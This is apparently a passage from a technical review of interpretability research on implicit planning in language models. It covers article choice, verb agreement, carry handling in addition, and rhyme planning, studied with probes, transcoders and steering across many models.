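Each description in the a/an task suggests a single noun, so one term dominates the sum over possible nouns that gives "an" its probability. Of the 458 descriptions, 353 need "a", so a model that always writes "a" is right 77 per cent of the time. The two smallest models did this. Recall of "an", the share of cases needing "an" in which the model wrote it, is therefore more informative than accuracy. It was zero for the two smallest models, higher for those with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and above 0.8 only for the model with 14 billion.

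The smaller models could often predict the expected noun but did not use it to choose the article. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, these models generally produced the expected noun in more than 60 per cent of cases. Even after the wrong article, the best of them produced it in 30 to 40 per cent of cases, resulting in phrases like "a accountant".

In the feature circuits of the largest model, features for "accountant" are active at "is". They strengthen features labelled *say "an"*, which raise the probability of "an". The accountant features seem to be the same ones that represent accountants in any text, with no special role in planning. Hanna and Ameisen also searched for such features automatically. A feature qualified if it was active at "is" and either it raised the probability of the planned noun or the noun appeared in five of the ten texts that activated the feature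 most.

They then set these planning features to zero in cases that a model had got right. The probability of the correct article fell if it was "an" but hardly moved if it was "a". In cases that a model had got wrong, they multiplied the features by five, which greatly raised the probability of "an" where it was correct, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, but again did almost nothing for "a". Multiplying randomly chosen active features by five brought no improvement, though setting random features to zero sometimes did some harm.

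The models thus seem to write "a" by default and to need the upcoming noun only to write "an" instead, so a correct "a" is not evidence of lookahead. In the "an" cases that the middle-sized models got wrong, far fewer planning features were active than in the ones they got right. These models seem to have a link from noun to article, but the signal it receives is often too weak to produce "an".

Probes alone could not have shown that the model uses the noun to choose the article, because a probe could find "accountant" at the word "is" even if the model ignored the noun when making that choice. The planning features account for only a small part of the total influence on the output, probably because much of the network's computation goes into establishing that either "a" or "an" comes next.

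### Does the noun really select the article?

The accountant features might raise the probability of "an" without any further step from noun to article, just because their output vector happens to resemble the one for "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while holding all the model's other features fixed, which left only the direct effects. Setting the planning features to zero now did less harm, and multiplying them by five lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. Most of the original effect must therefore pass through other features, such as *say "an"*.

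In a further test, researchers boosted the planning features while the models continued children's stories. The models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it. These features seem to prompt an article only where the context already calls for one.

Another possibility is that the model stores "an accountant" as a single phrase, in effect one long word. A model that splits a long word into two tokens has to produce the right first token, and few people would call that planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this explanation is much less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where the verb has to agree with a number that comes from a subtraction.

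On that task, the two smallest models failed when the answer called for "is", the 4-billion-parameter model scored just below chance, and the larger ones were always right. The small models could do the arithmetic but wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". As with the articles, setting the planning features to zero worsened performance on the rarer form, "is", and multiplying them by five improved it.

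This makes the stored-phrase explanation less likely, but the evidence is less clear than for the articles. With all other features held fixed, the interventions again had fairly weak effects, though stronger than in the a/an task, so some of the influence of the feature for 1 on "is" may be direct.

The Spanish results were weaker. Recall of "la", the less common article in the data, rose with model size but never passed 0.6, and changing the planning features had little effect because few were active. The active ones often responded to the English word, such as "octopus", which has no grammatical gender and so gives no basis for choosing between "el" and "la". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 may not be good enough at languages other than English and Chinese.

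They also found evidence of lookahead in Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, much as English has "one loaf of bread". The right measure word depends on the noun that follows. They wrote ten sentences and swapped the noun features between them. The measure word changed to the expected one in about 20 per cent of cases in the smallest model and up to 52 per cent in larger ones. With other features held fixed, the effect was about half as large, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. Ten sentences are too few for a firm conclusion, but the results suggest that the mechanism isn't limited to English articles.

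### Steering the answer to a question

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) studied the choice of article in 23 models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used steering, which adds a chosen vector to a hidden state and then lets the model continue as usual. Steering needs no transcoders, so it is much easier to apply to many models.

They worked with pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". For each noun, they ran the model on 13 questions that call for it as the answer and averaged the hidden states at one layer and position. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages, slightly enlarged because this made the effect more consistent:

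$$s_{\text{eye}\to\text{heart}} = 1.5\,\left(\bar{x}_{\text{heart}} - \bar{x}_{\text{eye}}\right)$$

They added this vector at a single position near the end of a new question about eyes, before the model began its answer. For each model, they chose the layer and position that worked best. The position was usually the last word of the question, but for the Llama and Qwen models it was the question mark when the question favored neither noun.

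Steering made the target noun more frequent and changed the article to match. When Maar and colleagues steered from "eye" towards "heart", "an" became rarer and "a" more common, and articles shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models. Changing the noun was harder. If a question strongly suggested one noun, steering produced the other noun much less often than a direct question about that noun would have. Steering worked better on neutral questions, such as "What large mammal is endangered?", to which either "elephant" or "whale" is a correct answer.

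These experiments cover far more models than the transcoder work, but they are less specific. The vector contains everything that differs between questions about eyes and questions about hearts, including their subject and possibly the article itself. Adding it may make the model treat a question about eyes as one about hearts. The model would then answer "a heart" whether or not it had represented the noun before choosing the article.

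Success on one task also doesn't imply a general ability to plan. In Gemma2 9B, the attention heads that carry information about the rhyme in couplets contribute little to answering questions. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found different circuits for different tasks, and suggest that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with whatever reduces their training loss most.

Maar and colleagues also ran a small test with Gemma3 27B on questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", with an answer that begins "Now there". The model might choose a singular or plural verb here without representing the number itself, which they call improvisation. They steered the model at the question mark, from questions with the answer 3 towards questions with the answer 1. On the keys question, the steered model wrote "is" in 93 per cent of its answers and "1" in 58 per cent. When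 they added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the steering vector must have carried something about the number as well as the verb.

Steering had much less effect on most other questions. On average, it changed the answer from 3 to 1 only about 9 per cent of the time. Steering in the opposite direction changed the verb to "are" in about half of the answers but never changed the number to 3. In those cases, the vector seems to have carried the verb form, or the plural, without the number that was supposed to determine it.

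## Addition written from the leading digit

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word, while the first digit of a sum can depend on the last digits of the numbers being added, however long they are. Addition is also convenient for experiments because researchers can check every answer and choose the column where the carry that determines the first digit starts.

### How a distant column decides the first digit

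The column sum is the total of the digits in one column, not counting any carry from the right. With only two numbers to add, the carry is always 0 or 1.

In both 147 + 252 = 399 and 147 + 255 = 402, the hundreds digits add to 3 and the tens digits add to 9, so the first digits of the answers differ only because of the units column.

The hundreds column depends on the columns to its right only through their sum, measured in hundreds. In the first sum, 47 + 52 = 99, or 0.99 hundreds. In the second, 47 + 55 = 102, or 1.02 hundreds. The carry is the whole-number part, 0 or 1. To get the first digit right, the model has to determine whether this value is at least 1, and here the two values differ by only 0.03.

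Most sums are easier. If two digits add up to 8 or less, their column never passes on a carry, and if they add up to 10 or more, it always does. Only a column sum of 9 leaves the matter open, because the column then passes on whatever comes in. Ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so with random digits the next column fails to settle the carry one time in ten. The column after that fails one time in ten as well. Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, use this to work out how often a limited lookahead falls short. If a model looks *m* columns ahead, and there are more than *m* columns to the right, the carry stays open with probability

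$$P(\text{carry still open}) = 10^{-m}$$

On random sums, a model that looks ahead three columns would have to guess the carry for only one digit in a thousand. Tests on such sums therefore can't easily distinguish a model that handles carries of any length from one that looks only a few columns ahead. To tell them apart, researchers need sums with long runs of columns that each add up to 9.

### Looking one column ahead

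In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues propose that language models look exactly one column ahead, so when the next column adds up to 9, the model has to guess whether that column carries. They tested this on Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B with prompts such as "147 + 255 = ", which the models answered without writing out intermediate steps.

Baeumel and colleagues first trained probes to read the three digits of the answer from the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, where the model computes the first digit. In Mistral and Gemma, which write one digit per token, the probes read the hundreds digit well and the tens digit less well. Their accuracy on the units digit never exceeded 24 per cent. The researchers conclude that these models ignore the units column when they write the first digit.

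The probe results alone don't justify that conclusion. An accuracy of 24 per cent is low, but it is above the 10 per cent or so expected from guessing. The first digit also depends only on whether the units column produces a carry, not on the units digit of the answer, so a model could represent the carry without representing that digit.

Stronger evidence comes from five sets of 100 sums, each with a different pattern of carries. The table shows how often each model got the first digit right.

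| Pattern | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, tens don't add up to 9 | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from units stops at tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Carry from units reaches hundreds | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77% | 81% | 100% |
| Carry starts in tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| No carry, tens add up to 9 | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71% | 86% | 100% |

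Mistral and Gemma made nearly all their mistakes in the two sets where the tens digits add up to 9, which is where a model with a short lookahead should fail. They sometimes missed a carry and sometimes added one that wasn't there.

But the models did better than guessing. Mistral averaged 74 per cent across the two difficult sets, and Gemma about 84 per cent. A model that ignored the units digits could not tell the sets apart. Guessing "no carry" more often would raise its accuracy on one set and lower it by about as much on the other, so its average would stay near 50 per cent. The units digits must therefore have influenced the models' choice of first digit, though not reliably.

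Baeumel and colleagues also calculate how often a model with one-column lookahead should get the first digit right. Two digits can add up to anything from 0 to 18, which makes 19 possible column sums. The rule settles the carry for 18 of them and guesses for the other:

$$\frac{18 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5}{19} = 0.974$$

Without an example in the prompt, Gemma scored 97.1 per cent and Mistral 94.6 per cent. With one example, they scored 98.0 and 97.5 per cent. Baeumel and colleagues describe this as an almost exact match with the prediction.

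The calculation treats all 19 column sums as equally likely, which they are not. Only one pair of digits adds up to 0, while ten pairs add up to 9. With random digits, the rule has to guess in 10 per cent of cases, not 1 in 19, and the prediction becomes

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$$

Three of the four measured scores are above this figure, and Mistral's score without an example is just below it. The corrected figure fits the results for the difficult sets, where the models also did better than the rule predicts.

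### Adding more than two numbers

Adding more numbers can produce larger carries. Four digits can add up to 36, so the units column can carry up to 3. Looking one column ahead then leaves the carry uncertain whenever the next column's sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. Baeumel and colleagues again weight all possible column sums equally and predict 87.8 per cent accuracy on the first digit. With random digits, a column sum is equally likely to end in any digit, so the carry is uncertain 30 per cent of the time and the predicted accuracy is 85 per cent.

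The table compares both predictions with the share of complete answers that the models got right without an example in the prompt.

| Numbers added | Largest carry from units | First digit, published prediction | First digit, random digits | Whole answer, Mistral | Whole answer, Gemma | Whole answer, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 97.4% | 95% | 93.4% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 2 | 92.8% | 90% | 64.9% | 66.4% | 95.5% |
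| 4 | 3 | 87.8% | 85% | 41.7% | 37.6% | 59.5% |
| 6 | 5 | 77.3% | 75% | 5.5% | 2.1% | 11.0% |

Baeumel and colleagues found that, with one example in the prompt, the accuracy of the first digit fell roughly as predicted. The predicted accuracy for eleven numbers is 54 per cent. The models did somewhat worse than predicted with eight or more numbers, and the researchers suspect that such sums are rare in training data.

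The agreement depends on the assumption that the model chooses between the two possible carries with equal probability whenever the carry is open, although one is often much likelier. For example, if four digits in the tens column add up to 27, the carry into the hundreds changes only if the units column carries a 3, which happens about 2 per cent of the time with random digits. A model that looked one column ahead and always picked the likelier carry would get about 95 per cent of these digits right, compared with 85 per cent for one that guessed evenly. The predicted decline therefore depends as much on the assumption of even guessing as on the short lookahead.

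Lookahead also can't account for all the errors. The units digit of an answer doesn't depend on a carry, so a model could compute it from the last column alone. Yet when adding four numbers with no example, Mistral got this digit right in only 64 per cent of cases and Gemma in 58 per cent. The models had trouble adding several digits in one column, even without a carry.

### Three-digit tokens

Llama-3-8B writes 402 as a single token, so it has to determine all three digits at once. Probes could decode all three at the last position of the prompt. The model also got every first digit right in the two sets that were difficult for Mistral and Gemma.

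The problem returns when numbers take up more than one token. For 111382 + 111634, Llama-3-8B's tokenizer splits the first number into 111 and 382 and the second into 111 and 634. The model writes the answer, 223016, as 223 followed by 016. The first token depends on the carry from adding 382 and 634. The tens digits, 8 and 3, add up to 11, which carries 1 into the hundreds. With that carry, the hundreds digits, 3 and 6, add up to 10, which carries 1 into the thousands and changes the first token from 222 to 223.

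Baeumel and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B 100 sums of this kind, 100 in which the carry started in the hundreds column, and 100 without carries. The model did well when there was no carry or the carry started in the hundreds, the nearest column outside the first token. When the carry started in the tens, its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply. They conclude that models with three-digit tokens also look one digit ahead, counting from the end of the token they are writing.

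The same network, however, resolves a carry that crosses two columns when all three columns are in one token. In 246 + 155, the carry from the units column changes the hundreds digit, and the network handled this correctly in all 100 sums of that kind. A general inability to follow a carry through a column that sums to 9 therefore can't explain its limit at the token boundary. Baeumel and colleagues did not test larger models, and they leave open whether training on harder sums would extend the lookahead.

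### The carry as a continuous estimate

A model might not look at a fixed number of columns at all. It could estimate the total value of the lower columns, such as 0.99 or 1.02, and round down. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, call this total the carry potential and define it as

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

where $r_1$ is the sum of the next column to the right, $r_2$ that of the column after it, and so on. For 147 + 255, the columns to the right of the hundreds add up to 9 and 12, so Φ = 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02. The carry is Φ rounded down.

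They suggest that the model estimates Φ with some error, which they treat as normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The model writes the wrong digit when the error pushes its estimate past a whole number. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, this happens with probability

$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. The first term covers carries that come out too small and the second covers carries that come out too large.

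To test this, Wen and colleagues gave 10,000 addition problems, each with three ten-digit numbers, to Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit per token. They started the model's answer with the problem and an equals sign, so it could not write out its working first. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so earlier mistakes could not cause the errors they studied.

As predicted, errors were common when Φ was close to a whole number and rare when it was about halfway between whole numbers. The formula fitted the error rates fairly well with σ at about 0.05 (R² = 0.80). σ was also about 0.05 for Qwen3-8B on twelve-digit numbers, and about 0.07 for Gemma-3-4B on ten-digit numbers. At the digit position studied most closely, 93 per cent of the wrong digits were off by exactly one.

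With σ = 0.05, the formula gives an error rate of 2 per cent at Φ = 0.90, 42 per cent at 0.99, 34 per cent at 1.02 and practically zero at 1.50. The one-column rule treats 0.90 and 0.99 alike, because the next column adds up to 9 in both. The noise model allows the units column some influence, which is needed to explain the results for Mistral and Gemma. If those models had the same σ as Qwen3-4B, and the units digits were random, the formula would give about 69 per cent correct when the units carry reaches the hundreds and about 76 per cent when the tens add up to 9 without a carry. The measured scores ran from 71 to 86 per cent, closer to these figures than to the 50 per cent expected from a coin flip.

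The "noise" σ measures how widely the model's estimates scatter from one sum to the next, but doesn't explain what goes wrong in any particular sum. The scatter isn't random, because a forward pass contains no random element and Wen and colleagues always took the most probable token. The value of σ also depends on the task. For Qwen3-4B, it rose from 0.05 with three numbers to 0.12 with four and 0.25 with five. At 0.25, the formula gives errors in about 5 per cent of cases even when Φ is exactly halfway between two whole numbers.

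Wen and colleagues used probes on the last layer to locate the errors in the calculation, and found that the model's information about the carry was less accurate than its information about its own column. When they combined the column sum read by one probe with the true carry, 96.0 per cent of the resulting digits were correct. When they combined the true column sum with the carry read by another probe, only 90.5 per cent were.

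They also tried to show that the carry estimate causes the choice of digit. They took two groups of sums, one in which the model wrote 4 when the carry was 1 and one in which it wrote 5 when the carry was 2, and steered last-layer states along the line between the two groups' average states. A small push changed the digit when a state's Φ was close to 2, and a larger push was needed when it was further away. This result is hard to interpret because the two groups differ in the digit as well as the carry. Just before the output, pushing states that produce a 4 towards states that produce a 5 should make a 5 more likely, however the model computed the carry.

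### Exact carries in small transformers

A transformer can write the leading digit first and still make few errors. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 small transformers with about 10 million parameters only on arithmetic. Of these, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million test questions, although they wrote their answers from the leading digit. Most of the addition models had two layers.

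From the networks' activations, Quirke and colleagues worked out a method that gives the exact carry. Each column first gets one of three values:

$$ST = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the digits add up to 8 or less} \\ 1 & \text{if they add up to 10 or more} \\ U & \text{if they add up to 9} \end{cases}$$

U stands for uncertain. In the units column, a sum of 9 has the value 0 because no carry can come in. To combine two neighbouring values, the method keeps the left one unless it is U, in which case it takes the right one. In 147 + 255, the tens column has the value U and the units column has the value 1, so the combined value is 1 and the first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. In 147 + 252, the units column has the value 0, so the first digit is 1 + 2 = 3. The rule works for any number of uncertain columns in a row. In 55555 + 44448 = 100003, every column but the last is uncertain, so they all take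 the value 1 from the units column.

A search program found components for each part of this method in all 27 accurate models that could do addition. In four of these models, Quirke and colleagues copied activations between sums to test whether the components had the expected effect. Changing only the carry that should decide a digit changed that digit, while copying activations from a sum with the same carry did not. They also switched off all of a five-digit model's 152 components except the 48 they had identified. The model kept 94 per cent of its accuracy, while random sets of 48 components kept none.

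The models varied in where they stored the carry. Different attention heads did the same job in different models, and several heads often held the same information. Soon after reading each column's digits, the models computed whether that column produces a carry on its own, but they generally combined these results only near the point where they wrote the affected digit. Quirke and colleagues did not establish that any particular head identifies the column that decides the carry.

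Accuracy depended on both the training data and the number of layers. Early models failed on long carries, so Quirke and colleagues made sums with rare carry patterns more frequent in training. An earlier one-layer model reached only 99 per cent accuracy and answered 555 + 446 with 901 instead of 1001. Adding attention heads or harder examples did not make a one-layer model as accurate as one with two layers and three heads.

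Wen and colleagues also examined models from this work. A partly trained one made most of its errors where Φ was close to a whole number, as Qwen3-4B did. In a fully trained one, the hidden states for different digits formed more clearly separated groups. Imprecise carries may therefore be a temporary stage in networks that are trained enough on addition. General language models are trained mostly on other text, where sums with long carries are rare.

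### Sums in commercial models

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to add two-digit numbers without computing a separate carry. For 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues traced two pathways that the model combines, one for the sum's rough size and one for its last digit. If the last digit is 5, the nearby candidates are 85, 95 and 105, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to select 95. The carry from 6 + 9 affects the result through the estimated size, so no component has to represent it separately.

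Quirke and colleagues contrast this mixture of lookup tables and size estimates with the exact method in their small models, and don't claim their results apply to commercial systems. The mixture works well for short sums. In a long sum, knowing the last digit doesn't help determine the first digit, and a size estimate has to be very precise to distinguish 0.99 from 1.02.

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested addition in five commercial models (Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 random pairs of numbers and asked each model "What is A + B? Write just the answer." Every model's accuracy fell well below 100 per cent as the numbers grew longer, and most already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could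 run code, because it then usually calculated the sum with a short program.

Most of the wrong answers come from two kinds of mistakes. In a close carry error, the first wrong digit is off by one, and the column to its right adds up to 9 or 10, including any carry it receives. The model has either carried a 1 from a 9 or failed to carry a 1 from a 10. In a misalignment error, the model has shifted one number sideways and added the wrong columns together. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if at least its first six digits matched a shifted sum. Together, the two kinds account for the following shares of wrong answers.

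| Model | Close carry or misalignment | More common kind |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Close carry |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Misalignment |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | Misalignment |

Claude Opus 4.1 is the only model whose errors mainly involve carries. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest combined share, but most of its errors come from misaligning the numbers.

Tokenization affects misalignment. GPT-5's tokenizer splits a long number into groups of three digits from the left, so a 20-digit number ends in a group of two. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number's length was a multiple of three. When GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 shifted a number, they most often shifted it by three places, the length of one token. The Gemini models, which appear to use a token for each digit, usually shifted it by one place. But the models with one-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall.

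For close carries, Bie and colleagues tested a simple model in which each one goes wrong with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. A sum with *n* close carries then comes out right with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-p)^n$$

About one column in five is a close carry, so a 75-digit sum has around 15 of them. If *p* were 2 per cent, a model would get about 74 per cent of such sums right. To check whether mistakes were independent, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries and recorded how many of those carries each model got right before its first mistake. The counts were often close to the prediction, and closest for Gemma 3 27B. Several models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry, near the end of the number.

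This pattern fits the noise model, because a close carry is one where the carry potential is within 0.1 of the threshold. Its fit with the one-column rule is less clear. A column can total 9 because its digits add up to 8 and it receives a carry of 1. The column's digits alone show that it can't pass on a carry, so a model following the rule should not make a mistake there. With random digits, the rule can resolve nearly half of all close carries. Bie and colleagues did not count errors on these separately, so their results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

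They also don't state whether models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned in hidden text before answering. If the models did, the mistakes could have occurred in that text rather than in a forward pass that was looking ahead. The tests are good evidence that these models were unreliable at long sums, but weak evidence about lookahead. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have different error rates.

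### Writing the units digit first

If a model writes the units digit first, it no longer needs to look ahead. For 147 + 255, it would write 2, then 0, then 4. Each digit depends only on its own column and the carry from the column before, and the model can recover this carry from what it has already written. It wrote 2 under 7 and 5, which add to 12, so the carry is 1.

*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison of the two orders. They trained a 10.6-million-parameter model from scratch on sums of numbers with up to three digits. With answers in the usual order, accuracy levelled off slightly above 85 per cent, even with 10,000 training examples. With reversed answers, it rose abruptly between 1,000 and 4,000 examples and reached nearly 100 per cent.

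"Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers" explains the difference between the two output orders with two lemmas. An algorithm that outputs the leading digit first needs all the digits of both numbers from the start. An algorithm that outputs the units digit first needs only one digit from each number and the carry from the previous step. This makes the function simpler at each step, so a model can learn it from fewer examples.

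The reversed examples also had a dollar sign at each end, which may explain part of the improvement, since Lee and colleagues had noticed that marking or padding the numbers improved accuracy in both orders. The six-layer model's 85 per cent is also not a limit for transformers, because Quirke and colleagues later trained two-layer models to add almost perfectly in the usual order. Those models were trained on between one and four million examples, many of them chosen for their difficult carries. The reversed order makes addition much easier to learn, but a network can also learn the usual order with enough suitable data.

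Reversing the answers can lower the accuracy of models that have already learned to write numbers normally. When Lee and colleagues continued training existing models on reversed sums, the unfamiliar format could interfere with what the models had learned before.

An autoregressive model has to be trained separately for each order, so such comparisons mix the effect of the order with the effect of the training. Kim and No avoided this by using diffusion models, which start with a blank answer and can fill in its positions in any order. This let them test two orders on the same trained network. In one, the model always filled in the digit it was most confident about, and in the other it started with the units and moved left. The model had to predict every digit itself in both cases.

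A very small network, with two layers and 350,000 parameters, trained on 20,000 sums of 32-digit numbers, solved all 10,000 ordinary test sums, whether it wrote the digits in order of confidence or started with the units. On sums with at least 28 consecutive columns that each add up to 9, it solved 99.2 per cent when it went by confidence and 100 per cent when it started with the units.

The difference was larger in LLaDA-8B, a general-purpose diffusion language model. Kim and No gave it four worked examples and then 200 sums for each length of carry chain, a run of columns in which each pair of digits adds up to 9.

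| Order of writing | Ordinary sums | Chain of 8 | Chain of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident digit first | 99.5% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| Units first | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Random | 95.0% | 56.0% | 48.5% |

The network was the same in each row, so the difference comes from the order alone. It shows how much accuracy a model can lose if it writes a digit before the digits that would reveal its carry. Kim and No did not test a strict order from the leading digit, so the results don't show how an autoregressive model would do on these sums.

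The model was highly confident in these mistakes. Of the 17 sums with a chain of 28 that LLaDA-8B got wrong, 15 had an error in the digit just to the left of the chain, which depends on the carry passing through it. The model gave these wrong digits an average probability of 96 per cent, and on average about half of the chain was still blank when it wrote them.

Kim and No also trained small networks with two methods that put more weight on what is already easy for a model. One of them, PUMA, trains the model on partly filled answers in which the most confident positions are already complete. The network trained this way solved 90.8 per cent of the sums with the longest chains when it filled in digits in order of confidence, and all of them when it started with the units. When it filled in the digit to the left of a chain before any digit of the chain itself, it always assumed an incoming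 carry of 1 if the column's own digits added up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. Those digits contain no information about the incoming carry, and this shortcut gave the correct digit in 441 of 751 cases.

The other method, PAPL, gives more weight in training to digits that the model already predicts well. A network trained this way still solved 99.9 per cent of ordinary sums. On the longest chains, it solved only 2.6 per cent when it chose the digit order by confidence and 3.0 per cent when it started with the units. Starting with the units makes each carry easy to recover, but this network had not learned to recover carries reliably.

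## Rhyming couplets and the word at the end of the line

Writing a rhyming couplet can require looking ahead a whole line. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the second line has to end in a word that makes sense and rhymes with "grab it", and the words before it have to fit that ending. "His hunger was like a starving" leads to "rabbit", while "His hunger was a powerful" leads to "habit".

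Rhyme is also convenient for experiments. The first line determines the sound of the second line's last word, so researchers know what to look for, and a program can check the result against a pronouncing dictionary. The words before the rhyme are free, so a model that looks ahead can adjust them to fit the ending. Because a couplet has many acceptable endings, researchers can steer a model from one to another and see what happens to the rest of the line.

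A model could also write couplets without any lookahead, which researchers call improvisation. It would write a sensible line about the carrot and, on reaching the last word, pick one that fits both the sentence and the rhyme. The first line is still in the text, so the model can look up the rhyme at that point. An improvising model would sometimes get stuck. For instance, no rhyme for "grab it" makes sense after "He ate it with a little salt and". But a good rhyme alone is no evidence of planning, because many words have plenty of rhymes, and Maar and colleagues point out that earlier poetry programs did well with fairly simple tools.

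Anthropic researchers report in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that they set out to show that Claude did not plan its rhymes. They expected to find one path through the network for sense and another for rhyme, meeting at the last word.

### The rabbit couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku with "A rhyming couplet:" and the line about the carrot. Taking the most likely token at each step, the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They then traced which features contributed to "rabbit". Their transcoder had 30 million features, each of which could contribute to the MLP outputs of several layers.

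An important part of the path ran through the line-break token. Features at "it", the last word of the first line, activated features for rhymes in "eet", "it" and "et". The rhyme features activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then strengthened features at the end of the second line that make the model more likely to write "rabbit" next.

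To test this path, the researchers changed the features at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected a feature for "green", which they had found in a different poem, it wrote a line that ended in "green" and made sense but didn't rhyme. They also tried suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" while adding "green" at each token in turn, and this changed the last word only when they did it at the line break.

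The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features contributed to "like", the fourth of the line's seven words, by strengthening features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model produced a transition that suited "habit" instead. They then had the model write the whole line 500 times under each intervention, and the sentence structure changed to reach the new ending.

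Finally, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it had written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". The wording of both new lines leads up to the last word, but that is hardly true of another example, about a bot named Claude "who tried to be helpful and green". One line that the researchers list as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal more than the word.

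The injections show that the model can write towards a word that researchers have inserted, but they are weaker evidence that it normally chooses a word in advance. The suppression experiments test this more directly because they removed features that the model had activated by itself. However, the detailed results come from a single couplet. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the transcoder missed some, or the model doesn't always plan. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment because Anthropic has released neither the model nor the transcoder.

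### Steering the rhyme in 23 models

Maar and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in the 23 open models from their work on articles, using the same steering method. They chose ten rhyme families, such as the words that rhyme with "night", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They set aside 20 lines per family for testing and computed the steering vectors from the other 85, at one token near the end of the line.

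For example, after "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma2 9B continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Steering it towards rhymes with "pain" made it end the line with "sun and rain" instead. In nearly all the models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model produced the correct one without steering. The exceptions were the versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B without instruction training, which rhymed poorly even when they weren't steered.

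To find out whether the words before the rhyme led up to it, Maar and colleagues devised a regeneration test. They removed the last word of the second line and had the model supply it without seeing the first line. From "And stood for years, enduring every", a model might produce "trick" again, or some other word. If it produces words that rhyme with "brick" more often than words from the average other rhyme family, the line itself must favour that rhyme. All the models passed this test. Lines they had written under steering favoured the new rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines favoured the original one. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in language models with at least 1 billion parameters.

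Shared subject matter could also explain the result for ordinary lines. First lines that end in "night" are often about darkness, and a second line about darkness may lead to "light" whether or not the model planned the rhyme. The steered lines are better evidence because their first lines belong to a different rhyme family, although a steering vector may also carry some of the subject matter of the lines used to make it. The test also doesn't show how early in a line the rhyme began to affect the wording. In the example about the house, "sun and" is enough to suggest "rain".

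Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues also found a feature that is active on words rhyming with "night" and again at the line break after the first line of a couplet. It is not active after the second line, when the rhyme is already complete. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active at line breaks.

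They then looked for the parts of Gemma2 9B that carry the rhyme into the second line. Attention in each layer consists of several heads, each with its own weights over earlier positions. Two heads, in layers 30 and 31, were especially important. In four couplets, copying the outputs of these two heads from a steered run into an unsteered one reproduced between 59 and 93 per cent of steering's effect on the choice between the two continuations. Both heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break throughout the second line, but they make a significant difference only at a few positions, usually towards the end.

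Gemma3 27B still rhymed well when the researchers blocked attention to only one of these two positions, but not when they blocked both, so it can evidently get the rhyme from either one.

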